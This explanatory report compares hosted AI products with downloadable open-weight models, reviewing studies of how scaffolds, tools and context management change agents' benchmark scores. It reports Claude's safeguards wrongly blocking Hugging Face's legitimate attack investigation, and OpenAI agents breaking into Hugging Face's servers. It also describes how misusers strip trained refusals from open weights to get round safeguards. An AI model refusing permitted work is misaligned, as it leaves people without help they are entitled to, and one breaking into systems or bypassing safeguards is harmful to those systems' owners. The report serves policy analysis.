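# How much of a hosted AI product's capability can be reproduced with downloadable model weights

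## What does a hosted AI product contain besides the model's weights?

A hosted AI product combines a large language model with web search, a place to run code, memory, safety filters and the software that connects them. The model is a computer program that continues text. What it knows and how well it reasons depend mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to the hosted product through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the weights as a file that anyone can download, run on their own or rented machines, and alter. Models released this way, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight models.

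The difference between a hosted product and downloadable weights matters for safety policy because providers attach many of their protections against misuse to the hosted product. Someone who downloads the weights avoids those protections but also lacks the product's search, code runner and other components. How effective the protections are therefore depends on how much of the product that person can rebuild around the weights.

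*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes seven levels of access to a model. They range from no access outside the company to unrestricted release of the weights, training data and code. The levels in between include, in order of increasing access, app-only use, API access, fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) and downloadable weights. For most models that people call "open source", developers release only the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) likewise defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer doesn't release code, data or computing power.

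The system layer of a hosted product is everything in it except the model's weights. Its main part is the scaffold, or harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool requests, manages its input and determines when the loop stops. A native scaffold is one made by the model's own developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code for the Claude models.

### One request, from question to answer

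Suppose a user asks a hosted assistant whether the cherry trees in Kyoto flower earlier than they did in 1950, and wants a chart. The steps below combine Anthropic's developer documentation with the general scheme in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent software. Products differ in the details and order of these steps.

1. Outside the weights: the scaffold assembles the text that the model will see. It contains the provider's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier conversations and the question. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the size of one hidden part. When a request offers Claude Opus 5.5 a tool, the API normally adds a system prompt of 286 tokens, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one.
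2. Outside the weights: a filter checks the question for signs of misuse.
3. In the weights: the model generates reasoning, a stretch of working text which concludes that the question needs a table of flowering dates. The limit on how long this may go on, and on how many attempts the model gets, is the reasoning budget, and that limit is a setting in the system layer.
4. In the weights: the model writes a tool call. This is a line of text in a fixed format with the name of a tool, "web_search", and a query about Kyoto flowering dates.
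5. Outside the weights: the provider's servers run the search and add the results to the context, the text that the model sees at its next step. In Anthropic's *Server tools* the developer can see both the call and the result but handles neither. Newer versions of the search tool also run code of their own to filter what comes back.
6. Both: the model writes a short program to fit a trend and draw the chart, and a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, runs it. If the program fails, the error message comes back as text, the model writes a corrected version, and the loop goes round again. On a long turn Anthropic's API may pause the loop and wait for the developer's software to resume it.
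7. Both: the context now holds several long web pages, so the scaffold replaces the older ones with a summary. Choosing what the model sees at each step is context management and belongs to the system layer. The words of the summary usually come from a model.
8. Both: the model composes a note that this user likes charts with the source printed underneath. Ordinary software stores the note, which is the only reason it survives the end of the conversation.
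9. Both: the model writes the answer, an output filter reads it, and the app displays it.

In the steps where the weights took part, they only produced text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Guo and colleagues describe an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is one or more models and H is the harness, a term they use broadly enough to cover most of the system layer. H has six parts: an interface that turns the outside world into text, a context manager, a control loop, an interface that turns text into actions, a store for files and state, and a layer that checks and restricts what happens. In their account, M is necessary but not sufficient, because a model does not by itself determine which actions are possible, where long-term state is stored, or how anyone notices a failure.

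### What the parts are made of

How easy each of these parts is to copy depends mostly on what kind of thing it is. Code is free to duplicate, computing power costs money with every use, and data and service contracts depend on a supplier's willingness to provide them.

| Component | What it is made of | Does a download of the weights include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Code and written instructions | No |
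| Web search | A service contract, with an index of the web (data) and computing power behind it | No |
| Code execution | Code and some computing power | No, though the user's own computer can do the work |
| Browser control | Code and a browser | No |
| Reasoning budget | Computing power | No. The ability to reason at length is in the weights; the user pays for running it |
| Memory | Code and stored data | No |
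| Connected accounts | Service contracts, permissions, and personal or company data | No |
| Safeguards | Refusals trained into the weights; filters, monitoring and account rules made of code, computing power and staff time | Only the trained refusals, and users can remove those |

The third column is nearly all "no", which exaggerates the download's disadvantage. *Tool reference* lists eleven tools that Anthropic provides to developers. Six run on Anthropic's servers, including web search, page fetching and code execution. The other five (memory, a command shell, a text editor, desktop control and browser control) run in the customer's application. Anthropic defines the format of the calls, and the customer supplies the machine and the software that carries them out. A paying developer who wants Claude to operate a browser therefore has to build or obtain much the same software as someone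 who wants a downloaded model to do it. According to OpenAI's *Using tools*, shell commands can run in OpenAI's containers or on the developer's own system.

Free versions of the code exist as well. Guo and colleagues name AutoGPT, OpenHands and OpenClaw as open-source platforms for building agents, and shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) let models call tools through a common format. Search is harder to reproduce. Anthropic charges for each web search on top of the price of the text, which suggests that each query uses a resource the provider has to run or buy.

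A model's name may not show which other components are in use. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* introduced web search, file search and computer use as built-in tools of an interface, the Responses API. In a current code example from OpenAI, the developer requests GPT-6 Astra and switches web search on with one extra line. Without that line, the model has to answer a question about today's news from its training data. A test result for "GPT-6 Astra" can therefore describe either of two rather different systems, so readers need to know which tools were on.

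### The skill travels with the weights and the tool stays behind

A model can learn in training to write a useful search query, notice that a page does not answer the question and repair a program after an error. According to Guo and colleagues, developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery from mistakes into the weights by having models practise in interactive environments. Anthropic trains Claude on the exact call formats of its shell, text editor, memory, desktop and browser tools, although the customer's software executes the calls.

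If a developer trains an open-weight model this way, the downloaded weights include the skill. Some indirect evidence suggests that open-weight developers do this. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims its open-weight Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Such work normally takes many rounds of editing files and running tests, so if the claim is true, downloadable weights already contain a good deal of tool skill. Moonshot would also have needed a scaffold and a machine to run the code, neither of which comes with the weights.

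If such a model is given the Kyoto question with no tools attached, it may write a perfectly good search call, but the call remains a line of text because no program is there to run it. Adding that program takes little work. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, which fits in a few dozen lines of code, the developer describes a weather tool and the model replies with a call that names San Francisco. The developer's program looks up the weather and returns "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", which the model turns into a sentence. The code doesn't replace the services behind these calls, since somebody still has to measure the weather and index the web.

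### The substitution argument and a reply to it

What a hosted product contains besides the weights matters beyond software development because it bears on how much safeguards can prevent. A provider can block dangerous requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. But someone it turns away can switch to an open-weight model and remove that model's safeguards. If that model does the job about as well, the provider's refusal mostly just delays the misuse.

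A provider's rules about who may use a model have no effect once everyone has the weights, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) adds that filters on inputs and outputs cannot constrain somebody who runs the model directly. The download does include the refusals that a developer trains into a model, but people can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A developer also cannot take a release back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find one elsewhere.

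Some users also switch to open-weight models when a hosted product refuses their request. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open-weight models, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because they misidentified it as an attempted exploit, and that the company used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead. Hugging Face had a legitimate purpose and its staff know these models better than almost anyone, so the case is weak evidence of how well an ordinary misuser would do.

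The weak point in the argument is the claim that an open model would serve a misuser about as well as a hosted product. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that misusers will have both weaker open-weight models without safeguards and stronger proprietary models with them, and that the two are complementary. On that assumption, the open model does not fully replace the hosted one, since misusers would otherwise have no reason to use both. The same paper puts the historical lag between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it at six months or more; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year. Both figures come from models' benchmark scores, but the misuser in the argument is choosing between a finished product and a file of model weights.

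A downloaded model is not an equal substitute for a hosted product, which also includes the software around the model. In a post on scaffolding, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list what this software does. It gives the model tools, trims its context, stores and deletes memories, supplies ready-written guidance for particular kinds of task, calls other models, and picks the best or most common of several attempts. A person with only the file has to supply all of that before seeing what the model can do. Evaluators face the same job, which they call elicitation. They use prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. For the largest models, even running the file is difficult. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that the misuse risk from those models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors, partly because serving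 and fine-tuning them takes expertise.

The reply has no force where the task needs no tools or the missing part is free code. It has more where the part is an expensive service that sellers can withhold. The scaffold could belong to either group, as Gundlach and colleagues explain using the accidental leak of Claude Code's scaffolding in March. If a scaffold works well with any model, a leak like that improves many models at once. But if models and scaffolds are developed together, so that each model performs at its best only in its native scaffold, the leaked code is worth much less without the matching weights. Their data don't show which is closer to the truth.

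### Marginal risk

Both the argument and the reply are about marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or existing technology such as web search. In 2024 they surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly did not assess marginal risk clearly.

Some invented numbers show what the definition measures. Say that a person with last year's open-weight model and an ordinary search engine completes 35 of 100 test tasks. With a newly released open-weight model and the same tools the person completes 40, and with the best hosted product 60. Measured against last year's tools, the release adds 5 tasks. The new model's own score of 40 is the wrong number to worry about, and the hosted product's 60 belongs in the baseline only if a misuser can actually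 get that much out of it. Now suppose the evaluators had tested the new model bare, with no search and nowhere to run code, and it had completed 20. They would have reported that the release adds nothing. (Test scores measure capability, of course, and harm depends on much else besides.)

A low marginal risk can also mislead when there are several releases in a row. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound. For example, if six releases each add 5 tasks to the one before, they add 30 in total, though no single release looks alarming. There is also disagreement about whether open models increase risk at all. In a letter of July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that open models "broaden defensive capability". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He gave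 the example of biology, where an attack might be quick but the defence would take years. Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, and several signatories have one in open models. He wants tests before release to decide whether open models pose an increased risk. The results of such tests can depend heavily on which tools the testers give the model.

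## How much does the software around a model change what it can do?

Researchers measure the effect of a scaffold by running one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds and comparing the scores. To measure the effect of the model, they keep the scaffold and change the model. In published comparisons, changing only the scaffold has moved a model's score by between 0.3 and 48 points out of 100.

An evaluator who uses a poor scaffold will underestimate a model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the model could do with the best available software and prompts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites earlier work by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of real software bugs with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks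 tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the rest. It treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. Nobody knows what the best possible scaffold is, so the true gap may be larger than any measured one.

Changing the scaffold changes many things at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agent software on medical tasks, keeps the tasks, model, context size and deadline fixed, but treats prompts, tool formats, retry rules and output limits as part of the scaffold. Two scaffolds may therefore score differently just because they have different limits on the length of a reply.

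### One set of scores, several answers

The smallest design that covers both experiments tests two models with two scaffolds, which gives four scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design as a minimum and cites an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of models' accuracy and cost on agent tasks. The example uses SWE-bench Verified Mini, a benchmark in which models have to fix a small set of real bugs in open-source software. One scaffold, SWE-agent, was built for this kind of work, and the other, HAL Generalist, is meant for all kinds of tasks.

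| | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 46% | 12% |

The better scaffold raises each model's score by 34 percentage points, and the better model raises the score in each scaffold by 22 points. The total improvement from the lowest score to the highest is 56 points, of which the scaffold seems to account for 61% and the model for 39%.

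Log-odds are another reasonable scale for measuring gains. Gundlach and colleagues use them because a rise from 94% to 95% often takes a larger improvement in ability than a one-point rise in the middle of the range. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For Sonnet 4.5, the odds are 68/32 with SWE-agent and 34/66 with the generalist scaffold, a difference of 1.42 in log-odds. The difference for GPT-5 is 1.83. On this scale, SWE-agent helped GPT-5 more than Sonnet 4.5, although both gained the same number of percentage points.

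The scaffold's share also depends on the order of the changes. If we start with GPT-5 in the generalist scaffold and change the scaffold before the model, the scaffold contributes 1.83 of the total of 2.75. If we change the model first, the scaffold contributes only 1.42. Dividing up the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) instead gives the scaffold an even larger share.

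| Method | Scaffold's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 61% | 39% |
| Log-odds, scaffold changed first | 67% | 33% |
| Log-odds, model changed first | 52% | 48% |
| Variance of the four percentages | 70% | 30% |

These shares hold only for these two models and these two scaffolds. The model's share would have been larger if HAL had compared Sonnet 4.5 with a much weaker model, and the scaffold's share would have been close to zero if it had used two nearly identical scaffolds. With no scaffold, both models would presumably have scored zero, since neither could have opened a file. It therefore makes sense to ask how much capability is lost by moving from one named scaffold to another, but no fixed percentage of a product's capability comes from its software.

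Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold, the software around a model, affected scores more than changing the model did, but their choice of models and scaffolds largely determined this result. They picked GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three were close together on a coding leaderboard. They ran each model on 100 bug-repair tasks, twice in each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold could not shorten its context or retry a failed step, while the fullest checked its work at every step and could roll back to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance due to scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance due to models.

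That ratio supports their thesis that the scaffold often matters more than the model, but they limit the thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength, and don't claim that 7.8 is universal. When models are similar, the choice of model necessarily explains little of the variance. The models' ranking also changed between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. Some of those reversals depend on very small differences. In one scaffold, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 were half a percentage point apart, which is one attempt in 200.

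### Measuring scaffolds in training compute

An older approach expresses the benefit of added software as an amount of extra training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. For example, a model might score 40% alone and 50% with a web browser. If reaching 50% without the browser would have taken five times as much computing power in training, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

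Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating training data. Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues cite LATS, a scaffold from 2023, as worth about a tenfold increase. When the reviewed enhancements needed fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that many people could enhance a frontier model and that governing such enhancements might be difficult.

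The measure is useful because it puts a browser and a larger training run on the same scale. It works less well when a tool supplies something that training cannot, such as this morning's news. The review also includes no original experiments and predates today's agent software. A gain measured on a 2023 model may be smaller on a newer model that learnt the same skill in training, or larger if the older model was too weak to use the tool properly.

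### Studies that find large effects

Starace published his hypotheses and design before collecting any data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. He used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question. They ran in three scaffolds:

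- ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model takes three roles and the rater reviews the actor's progress;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh context.

The largest effect was for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 84% on the harder questions with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the harder questions, and the same models' gaps on the easier questions were often small.

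The scaffolds also had different tools, contrary to the plan. ReAct had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two had search and an editor but no browser. The 28 points therefore reflect both the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them gives aclearer view of the loop's effect. Opus scored almost the same with both, at 1.20 and 1.29 log-odds above ReAct, so the tools may explain much of its gap. Other models' scores did vary with the scaffold's structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86.0% on the harder questions with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model in the study, dropped to 22.6% on the easier questions with planner-then-executor, clearly below its results with the other two scaffolds.

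Every model ran with its reasoning mode off to save money, which was another deviation from the plan. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do much of the planning that the two larger scaffolds impose, so they might add less to it. People who use these models for difficult work usually leave reasoning on, so the 28 points may not carry over to ordinary use.

Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL's records for 18 models, most of which HAL had run in both its generalist scaffold and one designed for the specific benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy for about one-hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a saving that large equals roughly two years of progress. The saving varied widely by task. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that lets the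 model debug its own code made models both more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, replacing the generalist scaffold with one built for research helped some models and hurt others.

They also compared how well models and scaffolds predict the results. Price and benchmark together accounted for about 52% of the variation in log-odds scores, and adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's did. This is weaker evidence than a planned experiment, because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from easy tasks. They tried to correct for this by including the benchmark first. They also note that the results depend on using HAL Generalist as the baseline, and that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their own benchmarks. Claude Opus did the data analysis under their guidance, and they present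 the post as a first pass.

On Claw-SWE-Bench, which fixes the prompt, budget and workspace, the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model shifted them by 29.4, according to *Doc2Harness* (2026).

### Studies that find small effects

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source programming scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. The test used 50 command-line tasks with a limit of 15 minutes each. Qwen solved 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in both of the others.

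With only 50 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a real difference. The 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax has a 95% interval of zero to 18 points. The experiment found no large difference among the three scaffolds, but it doesn't prove they are equal, because an 18-point difference would matter a good deal to an evaluator.

The differences in token use were far larger. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen). Vats and Golev suggest that the amount of text in each turn explains most of this, since the number of turns was similar, but they also mention that the programs count tokens differently. The counting differences deserve more weight than they give them. Goose's total works out at about 750 tokens a turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode, and 750 is very little for a program that would normally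 resend its instructions and history to the model each turn.

Other researchers have not found anything like a fortyfold difference between Goose and OpenCode. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), OpenCode was faster than Goose.

*BankerToolBench* contains 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a spreadsheet model of a takeover, which took human bankers five hours on average. An automated grader marks the files produced against a long list of criteria written by bankers. Lau and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 three times each in the same three scaffolds that Vats and Golev used. Opus scored 52.9 in Goose, 53.0 in OpenHands and 53.2 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.2 ranged from 54.5 to 56.7. Running times differed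 more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and almost 30 in OpenHands, where it also scored lowest.

The near-tie is notable because the tasks are long and depend heavily on tools. It may partly reflect the grading, since a score averaged over more than 100 criteria varies less than a pass-or-fail verdict. In Yao and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score varied little between scaffolds, but the proportion of tasks it completed perfectly varied by 9 points. Both benchmarks give partial credit for unfinished work, which may still be useless to the person who asked for it.

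*Harness-Bench*, the broadest of these studies, tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general office and software tasks. (It has another 26 tasks that involve images and other media.) For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a difference of 39.2. Changing the model within OpenCode moved the score by at most 11.7 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so chance could explain a difference of a point or two, but not one of 39.

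### Poor scaffolds and poor matches

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different kinds of scaffold. Several of the large effects come from comparisons with scaffolds that lacked something useful for the task. HAL Generalist has the model do everything by writing Python, while SWE-agent provides an interface for finding, editing and testing code. Starace's ReAct scaffold had no search tool, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed retries and checks from theirs. The small effects come from comparisons between complete, widely used agent programs, which can all edit files, run commands and recover from ordinary errors.

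The same pattern appears within *Harness-Bench*. Goose and Nanobot had the lowest average scores of the seven scaffolds. Without those two, the gap between scaffolds for Qwen3.8-27B shrinks from 39.2 points to 6.8, and eight of the ten models vary by 5.2 points or less. Kimi K3 has the largest remaining gap, scoring 9.5 points lower in Claude Code than in OpenCode. On tasks like these, choosing among the other five scaffolds usually changes the score by only a few points, though costs can still differ considerably.

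But a scaffold can work well in general and still have a feature that one model handles badly. In *BankerToolBench*, Goose came close to the other scaffolds and failed badly only with one small model. Yao and colleagues traced that failure partly to how Qwen chose among the tools it was offered.

The clearest evidence comes from *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested five current models in four scaffolds on three sets of tasks. The hardest set was 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which requires long sequences of commands. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in OpenHands but only 30% in PI, a scaffold with very few features. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Claude therefore led by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed by 30 in PI.

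Li and colleagues read the records of the runs to find out why. The models could usually repair their own mistakes. Of 133 cases in which a model diagnosed an error or patched the faulty part, 116 ended with the problem solved. Success often depended on whether the scaffold returned the error in a form the model could use. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs produces no message, and 34 runs stopped there. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided the problem by setting its own time limits. OpenHands does limit command time, but it also ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and this rule ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. In one case, it had worked out a complete design but had not yet written any code when the scaffold stopped the run.

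Small defects like these do more damage on long tasks because they have more chances to occur. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 5 to 16 points on the two easier sets and reached 27 on Terminal-Bench 4. Price was also a poor guide to quality. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, where it solved fewer tasks.

The practical difficulty for someone with downloaded weights is finding a scaffold that suits the model. Kimi K3, which is open-weight, solved 7 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and 18 in openJiuwen, a framework with a public programming interface. A person who tried only OpenHands would have seen the model solve fewer than half the tasks it could, and trying a second scaffold costs much less than training a second model. Evaluators testing a model before release face the same problem, so Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several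 scaffolds and taking the best result when the aim is to find a system's maximum capability.

### Do stronger models need less help?

If better models worked as well with simpler software, the elicitation gap would close as models improved. The evidence is mixed. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76). Starace had predicted this pattern and found it among the Anthropic models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus once he excluded the faulty runs. On the harder questions the gap did not fall, and Opus had the largest of the three Anthropic models.

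In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on the type of task. They tested ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, both best known for open-weight models, in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that lets the model type commands, and in OpenCode, a scaffold with many more features. On bug repair, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest, and it was only 0.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

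The pattern reversed on two benchmarks with more open-ended tasks. In one, ProgramBench, the model gets a working program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. Older models gained little or nothing from OpenCode on this task, and only the latest ones consistently did better with it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex scaffold compensates for a weak model on routine repairs, but that a model must be fairly strong to use the extra features on open-ended work. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, which would reduce the need for help on that task but not necessarily on others.

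If they are right, a scaffold that adds nothing to today's open-weight model could add a lot to next year's. Tests on routine tasks would also underestimate what better software can do on harder ones. However, the study covers only programming, and all the models ran with extended reasoning off, as in Starace's experiment.

### Which parts of a scaffold help

Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, using all 200 ProgramBench tasks. Two components helped consistently. Tools for reading, writing and finding files raised the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.6 and 3.5 points respectively. Subagents (separate runs of the model that report back to the main one) added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Each had a narrow job, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Written plans helped only slightly.

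Some additions to the software made the models perform worse. Context compression, which shortens old text to save space, cut the input by more than half but lowered the models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details they needed later. Subagents with general roles, such as "architecture design", also lowered the scores. A feature that saves money on one task may remove essential information on another.

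In two cases, the useful components changed how often the model ran the program it was copying. To copy a program called jq, Qwen3.7-Max in the minimal scaffold ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, exhausted its budget and produced a version that passed 25% of the tests. With all the components added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In the other case, the model in the minimal scaffold made the opposite mistake and did only 3 trial runs before it began to write. With all the components, it did 45, and its score rose from 62% to 75%.

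NanoHarness, Hu and colleagues' version with all the components, recovered about four-fifths of the improvement that the models got from Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| NanoHarness | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The open-source OpenCode came within 0.7 points of Claude Code for both models, so the commercial scaffold added almost nothing over free software on this kind of work. Claude Code was built for Anthropic's own models and may do more for those. ProgramBench also favours free software, because Hu and colleagues disconnected the test machines from the network and the models needed only files and a command line.

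## Does a model lose capability outside its own developer's product?

Qwen and DeepSeek models did about as well in the free OpenCode as in Anthropic's Claude Code, but Anthropic did not build Claude Code for those models, so a model might still do worse outside the software its own developer built for it. The replacement could lack a useful feature, which better software would fix. Or the developer could have trained the model to rely on details of the original product, in which case part of the problem would be in the weights.

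### How developers fit a model and a scaffold to each other

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make the more successful kinds of output more likely. If the task needs tools, the attempts have to run in some scaffold. A developer that uses its own scaffold gives the model practice with that scaffold's tool names, error messages and way of shortening old text. The developer can also adjust the scaffold to suit the model, for example by changing an editing command that the model keeps getting wrong. After several rounds of changes to both, the model and scaffold may work better together than either does with a substitute.

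Gundlach and colleagues speculated that Anthropic benefits from co-training, but OpenAI has described part of its own practice. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company keeps its models' earlier reasoning in the conversation and replaces history that has grown too long with summaries, both in training and when it runs the models in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

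Training may also affect how a model uses unfamiliar software. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. They used their own open-source scaffold, also called Prime Agent, which keeps a Python session open throughout the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. DeepSeek's own scaffold runs code in a similar way, so the model had probably practised working like this. But for all three models, the final results differed little between scaffolds compared with the random variation between runs.

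### What happens when a task outgrows the context window

A model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the scaffold sends it again. The context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once, limits how much that can be. Scaffolds deal with longer tasks in several ways, often in combination:

- Truncation deletes the oldest turns.
- Compaction has a model write a summary, which then takes the place of the old turns.
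- Note-taking has the model write down what it will need later, either in its visible replies or in a file.
- Reasoning replay sends back the private reasoning that the model wrote at earlier steps. Some scaffolds discard this reasoning even when there is plenty of room for it.

A model playing an unfamiliar game might work out at step 12 that a red tile opens the door. If that conclusion appears only in its private reasoning and the scaffold discards the reasoning, the model has to work it out again at step 13. If the model also put the conclusion in a visible reply, it stays in context until truncation removes that reply. A summary preserves the conclusion only if the summarizing model included it.

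The damage from truncating a model's history depends on whether the model can find the lost information again. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with artificial tasks in which the model sees a fact early on and needs it much later to choose among ten options. GPT-6 Luna chose correctly in all 200 trials with the full history but in only 15 with a truncated one, slightly below chance. When it could look the fact up again, it got all 200 right despite the truncation. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast, except that it declined to choose when it could not recover the fact.

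Asking GPT-6 Luna to write notes restating anything worth keeping raised its success rate on the unrecoverable facts only from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model used the fact every time its notes contained it, but they did so in only about a fifth of the trials. Summaries combined with notes preserved most of the facts that the model had worked out from clues, but fewer than half of those it had been shown. Lencevicius designed these tasks to make truncation remove the one thing that mattered, so ordinary work should suffer less.

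Truncation also cost roughly three to four times as much as keeping the full history, although it used fewer tokens. Providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of a recent request, and deleting the oldest turns changes that beginning.

Prime Agent makes summaries less risky by saving the original turns on disk, where the model can search them with Python. It also stores facts, instructions and working procedures for later sessions. In a background call, the model reads the record and proposes changes to this store, and the software keeps earlier versions in case a change makes it worse. The code for all of this is free, but models differ in how often they use it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested models on a long series of games in Prime Agent. When asked to keep notes, GLM-5.3 Flash wrote to the store in 79% of its games, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 18%.

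Stored experience can also mislead. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) interrupted models halfway through long programming and research tasks, then continued each run both with everything the model had learnt and with only the partly finished solution, stripped of the conversation, notes and code comments. With their experience intact, six of the seven models scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher on their next attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in one case DeepSeek had tried a good algorithm once, measured it as slow and given up on it. The run that kept this experience stayed with a weaker method, while the run without it tried the algorithm again and got it to work.

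The same researchers found that lessons from one task worked best for the model that wrote them. GLM-5.2 gained 0.040 on new tasks with its own lessons and lost 0.012 with LongCat-2.0's. They compared only this pair, but the result suggests that a model's notes, like its tools, may suit it better than they suit other models.

### The two results for GPT-6 Astra

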